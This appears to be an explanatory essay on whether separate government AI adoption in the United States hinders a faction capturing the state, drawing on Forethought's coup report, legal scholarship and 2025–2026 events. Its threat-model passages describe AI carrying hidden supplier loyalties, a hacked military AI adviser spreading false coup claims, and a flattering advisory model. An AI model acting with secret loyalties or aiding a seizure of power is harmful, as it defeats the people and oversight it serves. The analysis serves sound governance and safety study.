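# Fragmented government AI adoption as a barrier to capturing the state

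## What it means for a government's AI to be one instrument

Government agencies, armed services, states and local police forces buy their own AI systems with their own budgets, and each answers to its own superiors. Critics of bureaucracy tend to see this as waste. It may also make it harder for a small group to use the state's AI to seize or keep power, because the group would have to gain control of many systems instead of one. Researchers disagree about whether this protection is real and whether shared platforms and central rules remove it.

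Dispersion is the spread of a government's AI across separate bodies, suppliers, data stores and chains of authority. Consolidation is any step that puts those parts under shared systems, contracts, data or rules. Most consolidation happens for reasons unrelated to seizing power, such as getting a bulk discount. A faction is a small group seeking power outside lawful limits, and it may include the head of government, officers, officials or company leaders. Capture happens when a faction gains enough control of the state's AI to use it for the faction's own ends. Capture does not include a newly elected president using the agencies' AI to carry out a lawful policy.

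### Who might do the capturing

The people most likely to capture the state are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the most capable AI systems, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

A head of government already has lawful authority over much of the state and can press for AI that obeys the office. Forethought imagines a popular president who puts AI throughout the executive branch, demands that it prioritize presidential directives, and allows only minimal checks for legality.

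Lower-ranking officers and officials lack that authority and would have to take control by stealth or force. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a handful of officers with access to the best hacking tools break into the AI adviser that most of the military consults. They use it to tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support.

People at an AI supplier could build a secret loyalty into a system before the government receives it, giving the system a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its official users. Forethought judged in 2025 that doing this unnoticed to a prominent model would be very difficult, but expected it to become easier as AI took over AI development. A related fear, that a supplier might sabotage its product, has already reached the courts. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk. Judge Rita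 Lin found the designation unlawful in August, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She noted that the government was meanwhile discussing using a newer Anthropic model in sensitive work, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

A safeguard that stops one actor from capturing the state may not stop another. Hiring a second AI supplier limits the damage a disloyal company can do, but a president can still give orders to the agencies that use either supplier.

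Political scientists' terms for unlawful seizures of power do not neatly match the different kinds of captor. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This definition excludes seizures of power by the head of government, so Powell and Thyne removed 52 "self-coups" from their list of candidates. It also excludes seizures by a company's executives, unless they act with people inside the state.

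An executive coup is an unlawful seizure of power by a leader already in office. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) uses the term for a freely elected leader's sudden and outright suspension of the constitution, such as Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992. She counts five such cases in democracies during the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Her wider term, backsliding, means any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy. It covers executive and other coups, as well as what she calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on the office one at a time through votes, decrees and friendly courts.

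The term "executive coup" is used loosely. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* on AXRP, Davidson, a co-author of the report, applied it to Venezuela's decades-long slide, while allowing that nobody could say exactly when the coup happened. A slow coup is a problem for anyone relying on officials to resist, because each step has a legal form and there may never be a single plainly criminal order to refuse.

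### How the United States divides authority

The president heads the executive branch and oversees its fifteen departments, which include State, Treasury, Defense, and Health and Human Services. The president nominates each department's head, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them at will. Congress funds the departments and writes the statutes that define their duties.

Congress gave independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, more independence from the White House. Their members serve fixed terms, and the law has traditionally limited the president's power to fire them. It is uncertain how much of this independence will last. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes a Supreme Court that is embracing unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president control of all executive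 officials and decisions.

The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force belong to the Department of Defense, which President Donald Trump has rebranded the Department of War. Each service trains its own people and makes many of its own purchases, but all answer to the president as commander in chief.

The fifty states are separate from this structure. Each elects its own governor and legislature, raises its own taxes and has its own police, and the federal government cannot legally order a state to carry out a federal program. Congress and the federal courts are also outside the executive branch, and they can defund or forbid its actions.

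### Five layers at which AI can be separate or shared

The question of whether a government's AI is "one system" needs more than a yes or no, because two agencies can share some layers of their AI and keep others separate. It helps to consider each layer in turn.

The **model** is the trained system that produces the answers. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI, started with one company's models and later added others. When it went live in December 2025, it offered Google's Gemini, and staff who used it depended on Google's models. At the end of August 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, the model family that Elon Musk's xAI developed (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

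A **platform** is the service through which people reach a model, including its accounts, settings, logs and administrators. An enterprise platform is one that covers a whole department or government. GenAI.mil, the largest American example discussed here, had more than two million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Health and Human Services uses a separate platform, ChatGPT. 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT* describes its rollout to every employee under the department's own chief information officer.

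**Data** means the records that an AI system can read. Adding models to GenAI.mil did not give them access to every military record. They are cleared only for sensitive unclassified material, so classified records have to stay on other systems. Turkey provides a contrasting example, although it concerns an intelligence service's powers and not AI itself. Bermeo describes a law there that let the national intelligence organization, under a presidential appointee, collect data from any entity in the country without a judge's permission. A government with that power can combine its records no matter which computers store them.

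**Purchasing** covers who signs the contract and on what terms. The General Services Administration, the federal government's central buying office, negotiates "OneGov" deals that agencies can use. One offered Claude at a dollar per user, and *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that it was extended to the end of October 2026. California made its own arrangement with Anthropic in June, which *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) presents as part of Governor Gavin Newsom's effort to make the state a testing ground.

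**Command authority** is the power to decide what AI may do and whether an agency may use it at all. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that on February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models, Trump told most federal agencies to stop using the company's products immediately. The order covered agencies with quite different missions, but it did not bind California, and Newsom reached his agreement with Anthropic four months later. Officials within the executive branch may also disagree. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official insisted in September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, after the commerce secretary had indicated that the company and the president were "in tune".

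Before the February order, the State and Treasury departments both used Claude, though they had separate budgets and used it through different tools for different work. About 100 Treasury engineers wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a department spokesman told FedScoop. State employees used an internal chatbot, StateChat, which ran on Claude. A hidden flaw in the model could have affected both departments, even though an organization chart would have shown no connection between them.

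The president's order then reached both departments. State gave employees who had built custom assistants on Claude until March 6 to move to another tool, according to Defense One (2026). It also switched StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to a memo quoted in Geo News' *US State Department switches to OpenAI*. Treasury's engineers switched to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and began testing Grok. The order, which came through a shared chain of command, left Treasury with more suppliers than before, but the two departments still had one in common, now OpenAI.

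### Why it matters who can refuse

Governments have always relied on people to carry out orders, and people can refuse. Forethought starts from the premise that even dictators need others to fight, administer and work for them, which spreads power around. O'Keefe and colleagues list reasons an American official might resist a president. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, and a later administration might prosecute those who went along. Officials also have moral and political commitments, and some talk to the press. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up.

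An AI agent doing the same job would have none of these motives unless someone built in a substitute. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will optimize government AI to obey its superiors and ultimately the president. They also worry that AI agents could finish an unlawful action before a court had time to stop it.

Soldiers are the extreme case. Davidson told AXRP that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so their help in an executive coup would be very hard to get. Robots that replaced them would have whatever loyalties their makers and buyers chose. Davidson thinks it might currently be legal to program such robots simply to follow the commander in chief.

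Forethought is less sure than O'Keefe and colleagues that obedience is the default. It expects real pressure, above all in the military, for AI that follows the law. But it worries that this pressure could fail if a leader pushes hard enough, a war rushes deployment, or designers tell a system to obey both the law and the president without specifying which comes first.

Software can also refuse orders if its maker builds it to, and the maker can write limits on its use into the contract. The check then depends on a few companies and the officials who negotiate with them, rather than on a large workforce. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over such limits. Vincent recounts that Anthropic wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use the product for any purpose its leaders considered lawful.

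Most of this has not happened yet. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had yet to transform how the executive branch works, and they grant that it could make government more efficient and more responsive to voters. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is meant for unclassified planning, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. A tool that drafts a memo for an official does not replace the official. Assessing an agency therefore means finding out whose AI it uses and whether its orders still pass through someone who could refuse to carry them out.

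### Three views

Some argue that adopting AI separately across government protects against capture, because a faction would have to win control of many systems, from different suppliers and under different superiors. Each attempt would give somebody a chance to notice or refuse.

Others argue that separate computers and contracts matter little if the president can lawfully direct the heads of most of the government bodies involved.

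The remaining view favors consolidating government AI. Its supporters expect a few shared systems to be easier to secure, inspect and hold to common rules than many scattered ones.

Much of the disagreement turns on matters that evidence can reach:

- How many systems, and which ones, would a faction need to control?
- How many different suppliers stand behind agencies that look separate?
- When a central order about AI goes out, does every agency carry it out?
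- What changes when the armed services share a platform, or join up their networks?
- Can states and cities keep their data and systems out of federal hands?
- Did divided power stop coups and backsliding in the past, and do centralized governments such as Britain's and Singapore's run a greater risk than federal ones?

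## The case that separate adoption protects against capture

Supporters of dispersion think it makes capture slower and more likely to fail, though not impossible. The fullest version of this argument, written by Forethought in 2025, concerns AI well beyond what existed then: systems better than top human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and robots that could replace soldiers.

### How separate systems get in a faction's way

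A president who wants to turn a single government-wide AI system against opponents has to win over or replace the people who run it. If the tax agency, the Justice Department and each armed service run their own systems, the president needs the consent of people at every one of them. Forethought wants to keep this obstacle for autonomous weapons. It suggests preserving today's chain of command and giving lower-level officers a small group of machines each, so that a general could move a large force only through many human subordinates. It also suggests an alternative in which machines operate in a large group but several people must approve their orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that could veto unlawful orders.

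Separate bodies can also refuse to cooperate. In August 1971 John Dean, President Richard Nixon's White House counsel, wrote a memo on using the federal government against the administration's political enemies. The leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service declined to base audits on the resulting list, according to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026). White House agents still assembled income-tax data on journalists and critics, as Creative Computing (1976) recounted, so an agency can refuse to cooperate and still lose control of its records. But the White House needed tax officials to carry out the audits. If it could have instructed an AI system to select and conduct them, no official would have been in a position to refuse.

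Each additional person needed for a plot is someone who might expose it. If each person has only a 5% chance of alerting a judge, a journalist or Congress, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 64% with 20 people and 92% with 50. Assuming independence overstates these chances because fear tends to spread, but a plot still becomes harder to hide as it requires more people.

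Forethought expects that developers with similarly capable models could have those models monitor one another in high-stakes settings. If one developer is far ahead, outside auditors may lack the tools to find what it has hidden. For the same reason, Forethought wants legislators from several parties, not only the executive, to have access to the most capable systems.

Finally, joining systems that began apart takes time. Someone has to negotiate access, reconcile incompatible records and connect the networks. During that time, a court can issue an injunction or a legislature can cut off funding. The delay helps only if people outside the faction know what is happening and are willing to act, and AI that writes software presumably shortens it.

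### What Forethought recommends

Forethought recommends that governments develop military AI with several independent providers, so that if one has built secret loyalties into its products, its machines alone will be too few to carry out a coup. It also recommends independence among the developers whose models design and pilot the weapons, because if even separate manufacturers all used the same developer's AI to design their drones, that developer might be able to subvert every drone.

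It also recommends a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, because having more suppliers doesn't help if all the systems obey the same commander. It is hard to say how many systems would be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

Finally, Forethought advises against bringing the most advanced AI development into one national program unless other risks make it necessary. Some Americans have called for such a program, a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Its developers would understand secret loyalties far better than anyone checking their work, and if they audited it themselves, the AI systems doing the audit might be disloyal too. Without competitors, the program would have less reason to share its best capabilities. The military and civilian agencies would also depend on it for all their AI, so a hidden loyalty or security hole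 could affect all of them at once.

Forethought acknowledges that a single project might be safer in other ways. It could reduce racing between developers, spend more on safety and guard its models better against foreign theft. If a government centralizes, Forethought recommends that it choose a public-private partnership over nationalization, let several organizations sell access to the resulting models, and give courts and legislative committees oversight.

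These arguments do not justify bureaucratic sprawl, because a central purchasing office could satisfy the multi-provider rule by deliberately choosing unrelated suppliers. Separate contracts also do not guarantee compliance, since a hundred agencies could all pick the same model. The evidence for the recommendations is thin as well, consisting of scenarios and analogies with coups carried out by people.

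### Redundancy and rivalry

The idea that untidy government can be safer is much older than AI. In his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government against reformers who wanted to eliminate it. He borrowed from engineering, where designers add backup parts so that a machine keeps working when one fails. He saw the US Constitution as full of such redundancy, with its two legislative chambers, state and federal governments, and vetoes and overrides.

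Suppose a faction needs to win over five agencies and has an even chance with each. If the agencies decide independently, its chance of getting all five is about 3% (one half to the fifth power). If a single event settles the matter for all five, such as an order that each obeys because the others are obeying it, the chance may be close to one half. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can make five agencies offer little more protection than one. Applying this reasoning to politics is harder than applying it to machines, because a faction acts deliberately and can choose which agency to approach first and learn from the attempt.

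In *Internal Separation of Powers*, Katyal (2006) argued that agencies with overlapping duties could help check the president. Katyal, a law professor at Georgetown, thought Congress had largely stopped restraining the president after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He blamed party loyalty and a 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress cancel executive actions without passing a new law. Since that decision, Congress has usually needed a majority large enough to override a presidential veto to cancel such an action. Katyal therefore proposed restraining the president from inside the executive branch, through overlapping agencies that had to persuade one another, more secure careers for civil servants, and mandatory reports to Congress.

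One of Katyal's models was the State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets employees anywhere in the world send objections to the department's leaders. In the shorter *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (Katyal, 2006), he wrote that people who use it are often promoted. He also proposed an official to settle legal disputes between agencies, because the Justice Department lawyers who do this also advise the president and are tempted to say what the president wants to hear. He would have let the president override that official, but thought that modest friction could still discourage abuse.

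By this reasoning, the State and Defense departments should have AI advisers that can reach different conclusions about the same crisis. If both used the same adviser, they could agree because it gave them the same advice, without either department persuading the other.

Michaels (2015), in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, also found rivalry within each agency, where he described power as split between politically appointed leaders, an independent civil service and the outside groups that take part in regulation. He saw this arrangement as restoring the Framers' design, in which institutions with different interests hold one another back. His main worry was privatization, which he thought weakened the civil service. His theory exposes a gap in the case for separate adoption. If an agency replaced its civil servants with a supplier's AI, it would lose one of its internal rivals,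 even if other agencies chose different suppliers.

### The national data center

In the 1960s, when computers made it practical to combine government files, the United States publicly debated whether to keep them dispersed. According to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a committee of social scientists under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles reported in April 1965 that 20 federal statistical agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often could not get at the data, or did not know it existed. The committee proposed a national data center to preserve the data and make it available.

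Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, endorsed the plan that December. He thought that collecting the tapes in one building would achieve little unless the center could also link records from different agencies. In October 1966, a government task force under Carl Kaysen went further and proposed a director of federal statistics in the Executive Office of the President, who would oversee both the new center and the Census Bureau. In the terms used for AI, this would have consolidated command authority as well as data.

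None of these men wanted to spy on anyone, and Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who led the House hearings on the plan, accepted this. Gallagher worried about what an innocent statistical center might become after years of pressure to add more information about individuals. The writer Vance Packard told the hearings that an American Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". Editors at *The Wall Street Journal* did not want the public's liberties to depend on the whims of officials, and noted that federal agencies were already known to harass people and businesses.

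Most of the objectors feared snooping, errors and leaks rather than capture. Canon Michael Hamilton came closer to discussing capture in a sermon at Washington Cathedral in September 1966. He pointed out that evil men could gain control of a system and dismantle its safeguards, and asked what would happen if a tyrant got hold of the files. He still thought the country should proceed, cautiously.

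The planners handled the criticism badly. Dunn later called his scant discussion of privacy "a gigantic oversight", and Kaysen privately complained that Gallagher's criticisms were annoying. Ruggles argued more convincingly that putting files in one place could sometimes protect them better. But in August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until someone had fully explored the technical means of protecting privacy, and the government never built it.

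Kraus treats the controversy as one of several that culminated in the Privacy Act of 1974. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) likewise traces the law's roots to House privacy hearings that began in 1965. Much of the urgency came from Watergate and from a four-year Senate inquiry that found 858 federal data banks holding more than 1.25 billion records on individuals. The resulting study, *Federal Data Banks and Constitutional Rights*, called for explicit statutory authority for each data bank.

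Congress passed a more limited law, the Privacy Act, which bars a federal agency from disclosing a person's record to anyone else, including another agency, without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. Agencies also generally may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as whom they worship with or what they publish. They must publish a notice describing each system of records, and an official who willfully keeps a system without that notice commits a crime.

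The Act's exceptions are wide. An agency may share records for a "routine use" that it has announced and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. It may also share them for law enforcement if the head of another agency asks in writing. The Act therefore made it legally harder for the government to combine federal files but did not forbid it.

### Does a safeguard have to be deliberate?

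Federal statistics were scattered because agencies had gathered much of the data for their own operations and kept it where they used it, rather than to prevent abuse of power. Much of today's dispersion in AI likewise comes from separate budgets and existing contracts. A skeptic can fairly ask whether dispersion that arose by accident should count as a safeguard.

A barrier can restrain people even if nobody designed it. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) calls a barrier a "latent structural constraint" when it exists only because something happens to be difficult or expensive. People long had some anonymity, for example, because searching through large amounts of information cost too much. Forethought describes a similar limit on governments, which often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Understaffing can protect dissidents by accident, and cheap AI labor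 could make it much easier to enforce minor laws selectively against a leader's opponents.

But Surden explains that new technology can suddenly remove such a barrier, and lawmakers may not realize they were relying on it until it is gone. This nearly happened to federal records in the 1960s. The journalist Jack Star observed in *Look* magazine in 1968 that even without an official center, agencies able to match one another's files already had something close to one. Surden advises looking for these barriers early and deciding which to replace with law. A law can also be more precise than scattered files, which had hindered honest researchers along with everyone else.

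Legal scholars disagree about how much protection complexity alone provides. Elizabeth Magill argued in 2001 that power in American government was already diffuse enough to make fears of dangerous concentration unwarranted. Katyal replied five years later that events since then had weakened this claim. The checks inside the executive branch had been informal and inconsistent, and he thought the years after September 11 had "decimated" them, so he wanted a statute. Rodríguez was more hopeful in *Complexity as Constraint* (2015), arguing that the scale of government and the variety of interests within it work against concentration, whatever the formal design. She admitted that this would be of limited comfort to anyone who wants predictable checks.

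Katyal's position seems stronger for AI. The variety that Rodríguez relies on comes largely from people with different training, careers and loyalties. Agencies could keep their separate names and budgets while handing more and more of those people's work to similar models.

A safeguard can be useful even if it can be removed. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could strip away many protections on the way to seizing power, but it suspects that many potential usurpers would act only if they had an easy chance. Separate systems remove that easy chance, because someone would first have to connect them and explain why. Forethought also expects protections to last longer when removing them requires another party's agreement, as with the terms of a supplier's contract. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a determined government can put considerable pressure on the other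 party.

Dispersion that arose by accident has fewer defenders. Separate AI systems may survive only until someone offers a cheaper shared one, and officials may accept it without any bad intentions. The Ruggles committee recognized that its data center might require new legislation, and Congress had more than three years to object. But a department head who wants to move every employee onto a single AI service may only need to sign a contract.

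## The case that presidential authority overrides technical separation

Five departments can buy five unrelated AI systems and still answer to one president, who can tell all five how to use them. On this argument, command authority matters most, and counting suppliers and platforms does not measure it. How far this is true depends on the president's legal power to direct and dismiss officials, which grew considerably in June 2026, and on whether presidential orders change what agencies do.

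### Whom the president can fire

Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Supporters of unitary executive theory infer that anyone who carries out federal law is using the president's power, and that the president must therefore be able to control them. Apart from impeachment, the Constitution has no provision for removing officials, and lawyers have argued over the theory mostly in cases about firing them.

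In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court sided with Woodrow Wilson, who had fired a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that presidents must be able to remove people for whom they can no longer be responsible. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court limited that principle. Franklin Roosevelt had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The Court held that Congress could protect the commissioners' jobs because their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive.

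In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld job protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. Only Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that all executive power belongs to the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), a majority accepted much of his reasoning and struck down job protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

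In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that writing binding rules, judging violations and suing companies in federal court, as the FTC does, are all executive work, which the president must control.

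The president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that Congress had also given such agencies vast powers to make law and decide disputes. The president now controls all of that power, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means* explains. A commission that chooses its own AI supplier, or refuses to give the White House its records, can no longer rely on its members' fixed terms for protection.

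The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The Congressional Research Service reads *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, as upholding job protection for the Fed's governors because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case before firing her.

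The Court did not settle how far the president's power extends below agency heads. In *Slaughter's Silence*, University of Minnesota law professor Bednar (2026) notes that Roberts wrote about the president's "subordinates" and avoided the usual distinction between principal officers, the inferior officers they supervise, and ordinary employees. Under *United States v. Perkins* (1886), Congress can limit the firing of inferior officers. Bednar thinks *Slaughter* is best read as leaving that rule in place, but expects the administration to argue otherwise.

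The administration has so far lost at least twice in court over such firings. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first ruling, in favor of Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whom the administration fired in February 2025. The judge found that *Perkins* was still good law. The second case, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), concerned Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the department had dismissed by an email citing Article II. Judge Furman ruled for her in October 2026 and ordered her reinstatement with back pay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary. Higher courts may disagree. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported in August that an appeals court would take up the dismissal of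 two immigration judges that fall.

### Sending the president's preferences down

Alan Rozenshtein, another Minnesota law professor and a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks these constitutional fights have always mattered less than logistics. One person cannot supervise some 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. Career staff can stall an order, misread it, or never hear of it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the Army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove this limit by applying the president's preferences to decisions that no president has time to consider.

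He imagines "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts and updated as new ones appear. Agencies would route every memo through it. Today, when an analyst at the Environmental Protection Agency drafts guidance on wetlands permits, the analyst's colleagues and supervisor probably settle it among themselves, since even the most wonkish president can follow only 20 or 30 issues. TrumpGPT would compare the draft with the president's statements about energy, predict an objection to a clause that slows drilling, and flag the clause. The analyst could delete it or defend it to a boss who had seen the flag. Nobody in the White House would have read the memo, and the president might never have had an opinion about wetlands.

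Rozenshtein described a stricter version to the law professor Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before adopting any policy. He thought individual rulings would be easier to automate than policymaking. An agency could score every asylum application with one model, and each new president could adjust it toward refusing or approving nearly everyone.

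White House staff would show the president a tiny sample of the model's decisions and ask for corrections, to stop the model drifting away from the president's views. If agencies ran a million documents a year through the model and the president checked 20 a week, the president would see about one in a thousand. Whoever chose the sample and decided how much more a recent speech should count than an old one would have considerable power. A few aides might capture such a system while the president believed it was working as intended.

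The closest thing to a trial run came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office. In early 2025 it used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email, according to Rozenshtein's lecture. After another email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was critical. Meta could not have stopped this, because anyone could download the model for free. But less than two months after the lecture, Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that he did not know how far DOGE had got, and called the effort "very abortive". The episode is decent evidence that a central office can start screening staff cheaply, but poor evidence that screening produces control.

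Goldsmith also raised the case of a second strike on a suspected drug boat, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. He asked why a model would have reflected the president's wishes better than the defense secretary and the commander did, and he doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would in fact have ordered the strike, and admitted that Trump's preferences are unstable. But he replied that the model only needs to do better than the existing chain of human subordinates, and that even a 10% stronger presidency would be a very big change. His reply is more convincing for routine rulings, which agencies make in huge numbers without any political appointee watching, than for a crisis, when the people who know the president best are already involved in the decision.

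### Sending information up

DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, disagrees with Rozenshtein in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*. DiNapoli expects the larger gain in power to come from sending information up to a single model that helps the president decide.

DiNapoli outlines a hub-and-spoke design in which the president would use a single interface connected to several AI agents, each reading a different stream of classified or unclassified data. Each agent might cover a department, such as State or the Treasury, or a task, such as briefings or legal analysis. He prefers several agents to one because, if their data stay separate, a false claim from one need not spread to the others. This separation would help protect the president from misleading software, but it is no safeguard against presidential abuse of power.

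Few existing rules would restrict a president's use of an AI model for advice. Most limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. DiNapoli finds firmer limits in the Fourth Amendment's restrictions on monitoring Americans and in the Presidential Records Act, which could require the White House to keep some of the model's records. He thinks such a model is inevitable, mainly because company executives and the president's own subordinates already use AI and the president will not want to fall behind them. That motive doesn't show that the model would give good advice, and DiNapoli warns that a flattering model could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

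The two designs place demands on different layers. Rozenshtein's needs a common check in the agencies' daily work. The agencies could use different suppliers, because the White House could send the same instructions and file of presidential statements to each agency's model. But it would have to get the check installed in every agency's software and make sure that staff did not work around it. An enterprise platform would make this much easier, since one group of administrators could switch the check on for everyone.

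DiNapoli's model needs no common software. State and Treasury could use rival companies' products on separate networks, and the hub would still work if both departments handed over their data. Separate suppliers would therefore barely hinder it, but separate data stores with legal limits on who may read them would be a real obstacle. The model also delivers less, because a president who learns that Treasury is stalling still has to make it act. In Goldsmith's description, DOGE does both, because a White House team goes into an agency, extracts information, and lets the White House impose its orders.

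### From legal authority to working control

O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to strengthen a president's hold on the agencies for reasons beyond obedience. Engineers will build government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work. When AI agents act too fast for a court to stop them, the people they harm will have to sue for compensation, which is hard to win from the federal government. Victims may be unable to prove that the government was responsible, for example when someone hacks a politician's accounts.

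O'Keefe and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis with a list of research questions, and they report no tests of it. It explains why presidential authority might turn into control more easily than it used to, but a president has always needed more than willing staff.

Statutes and regulations often assign a decision to a particular official. FEMA's rules, for example, let its chief financial officer approve certain disaster-management costs. A president who wants a different answer has to persuade that official, get a superior to overrule the decision, or find a replacement, who needs Senate approval for the most senior posts. AI would leave these formalities in place. Rozenshtein expects courts to keep requiring a human to appear for the government. But an official who signs whatever the software recommends exercises no judgment. Baker and colleagues argue that job protection for inferior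 officers does not weaken the president, because their superiors can always override them. Superiors have had time to review only a few decisions, and software that screened all of them would make overriding far more common.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners before an agency can act, or a supermajority vote that would usually need someone from the minority party. AI cannot count toward that minimum or cast those votes. But such rules can only stop an agency from acting, which sometimes suits a president. Bednar points out that, after *Slaughter*, presidents can shut down a commission by firing enough of its members.

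Congress's control of spending should survive better, because AI systems still need contracts and computers. Congress could refuse to fund DiNapoli's presidential model unless it preserved every prompt, output and log. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should approve individual AI systems for particular functions. But any president could veto such conditions, and AI would also weaken the restraint that understaffing imposes. Rozenshtein argues that Congress wrote many harsh laws on the assumption that agencies could afford to enforce them only occasionally. He reports that 20 people using AI on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that analyzes video, do what once took 2,000. A gain anywhere near that size in immigration or tax enforcement could let a budget meant for selected cases cover nearly all of them.

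Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, are more vulnerable. Rozenshtein would like a new inspector general for AI, with technical experts and access to classified systems, but warns that agencies can capture the inspectors who oversee them. Inspectors also rely on employees to come forward. In 2024, 72% of federal employees believed they could report lawbreaking without fear of reprisal. In a more recent survey that Bednar cites, only 22.5% were confident of avoiding retaliation. The questions differed slightly, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but the wording is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

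An AI agent could keep a complete record of its instructions, which few human officials do, although it will not report wrongdoing to an inspector out of conscience. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design government AI to send live updates to congressional committees or comply automatically with subpoenas. Such designs might make oversight easier than it is today, but only if someone the president cannot fire had the right to read the records.

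Courts still rule against presidents, as they did over the ban on Anthropic, but they do so slowly. Comey waited 15 months for her judgment, and Comans waited about 17. Most dismissed employees must first go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now fire. According to Baker and colleagues, the board has held that it cannot hear cases from anyone the agency can characterize as an inferior officer. Even a victory may come too late to restore employees' jobs. Bednar describes a case in which Judge William Alsup found that the administration had unlawfully fired thousands of probationary employees but declined to reinstate them. By then, many had found other work and their agencies had reorganized. AI that made and carried out decisions in minutes would let an agency do more harm before a court ruled, although a judge could still order the agency to stop using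 the system.

The staff who slow things down are the obstacle most exposed to AI, and they are already losing legal protection. *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump gave agencies a week to convert about 8,000 employees in jobs the administration considers policy-related to at-will status. By August the State Department was looking for more employees to convert, according to *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026).

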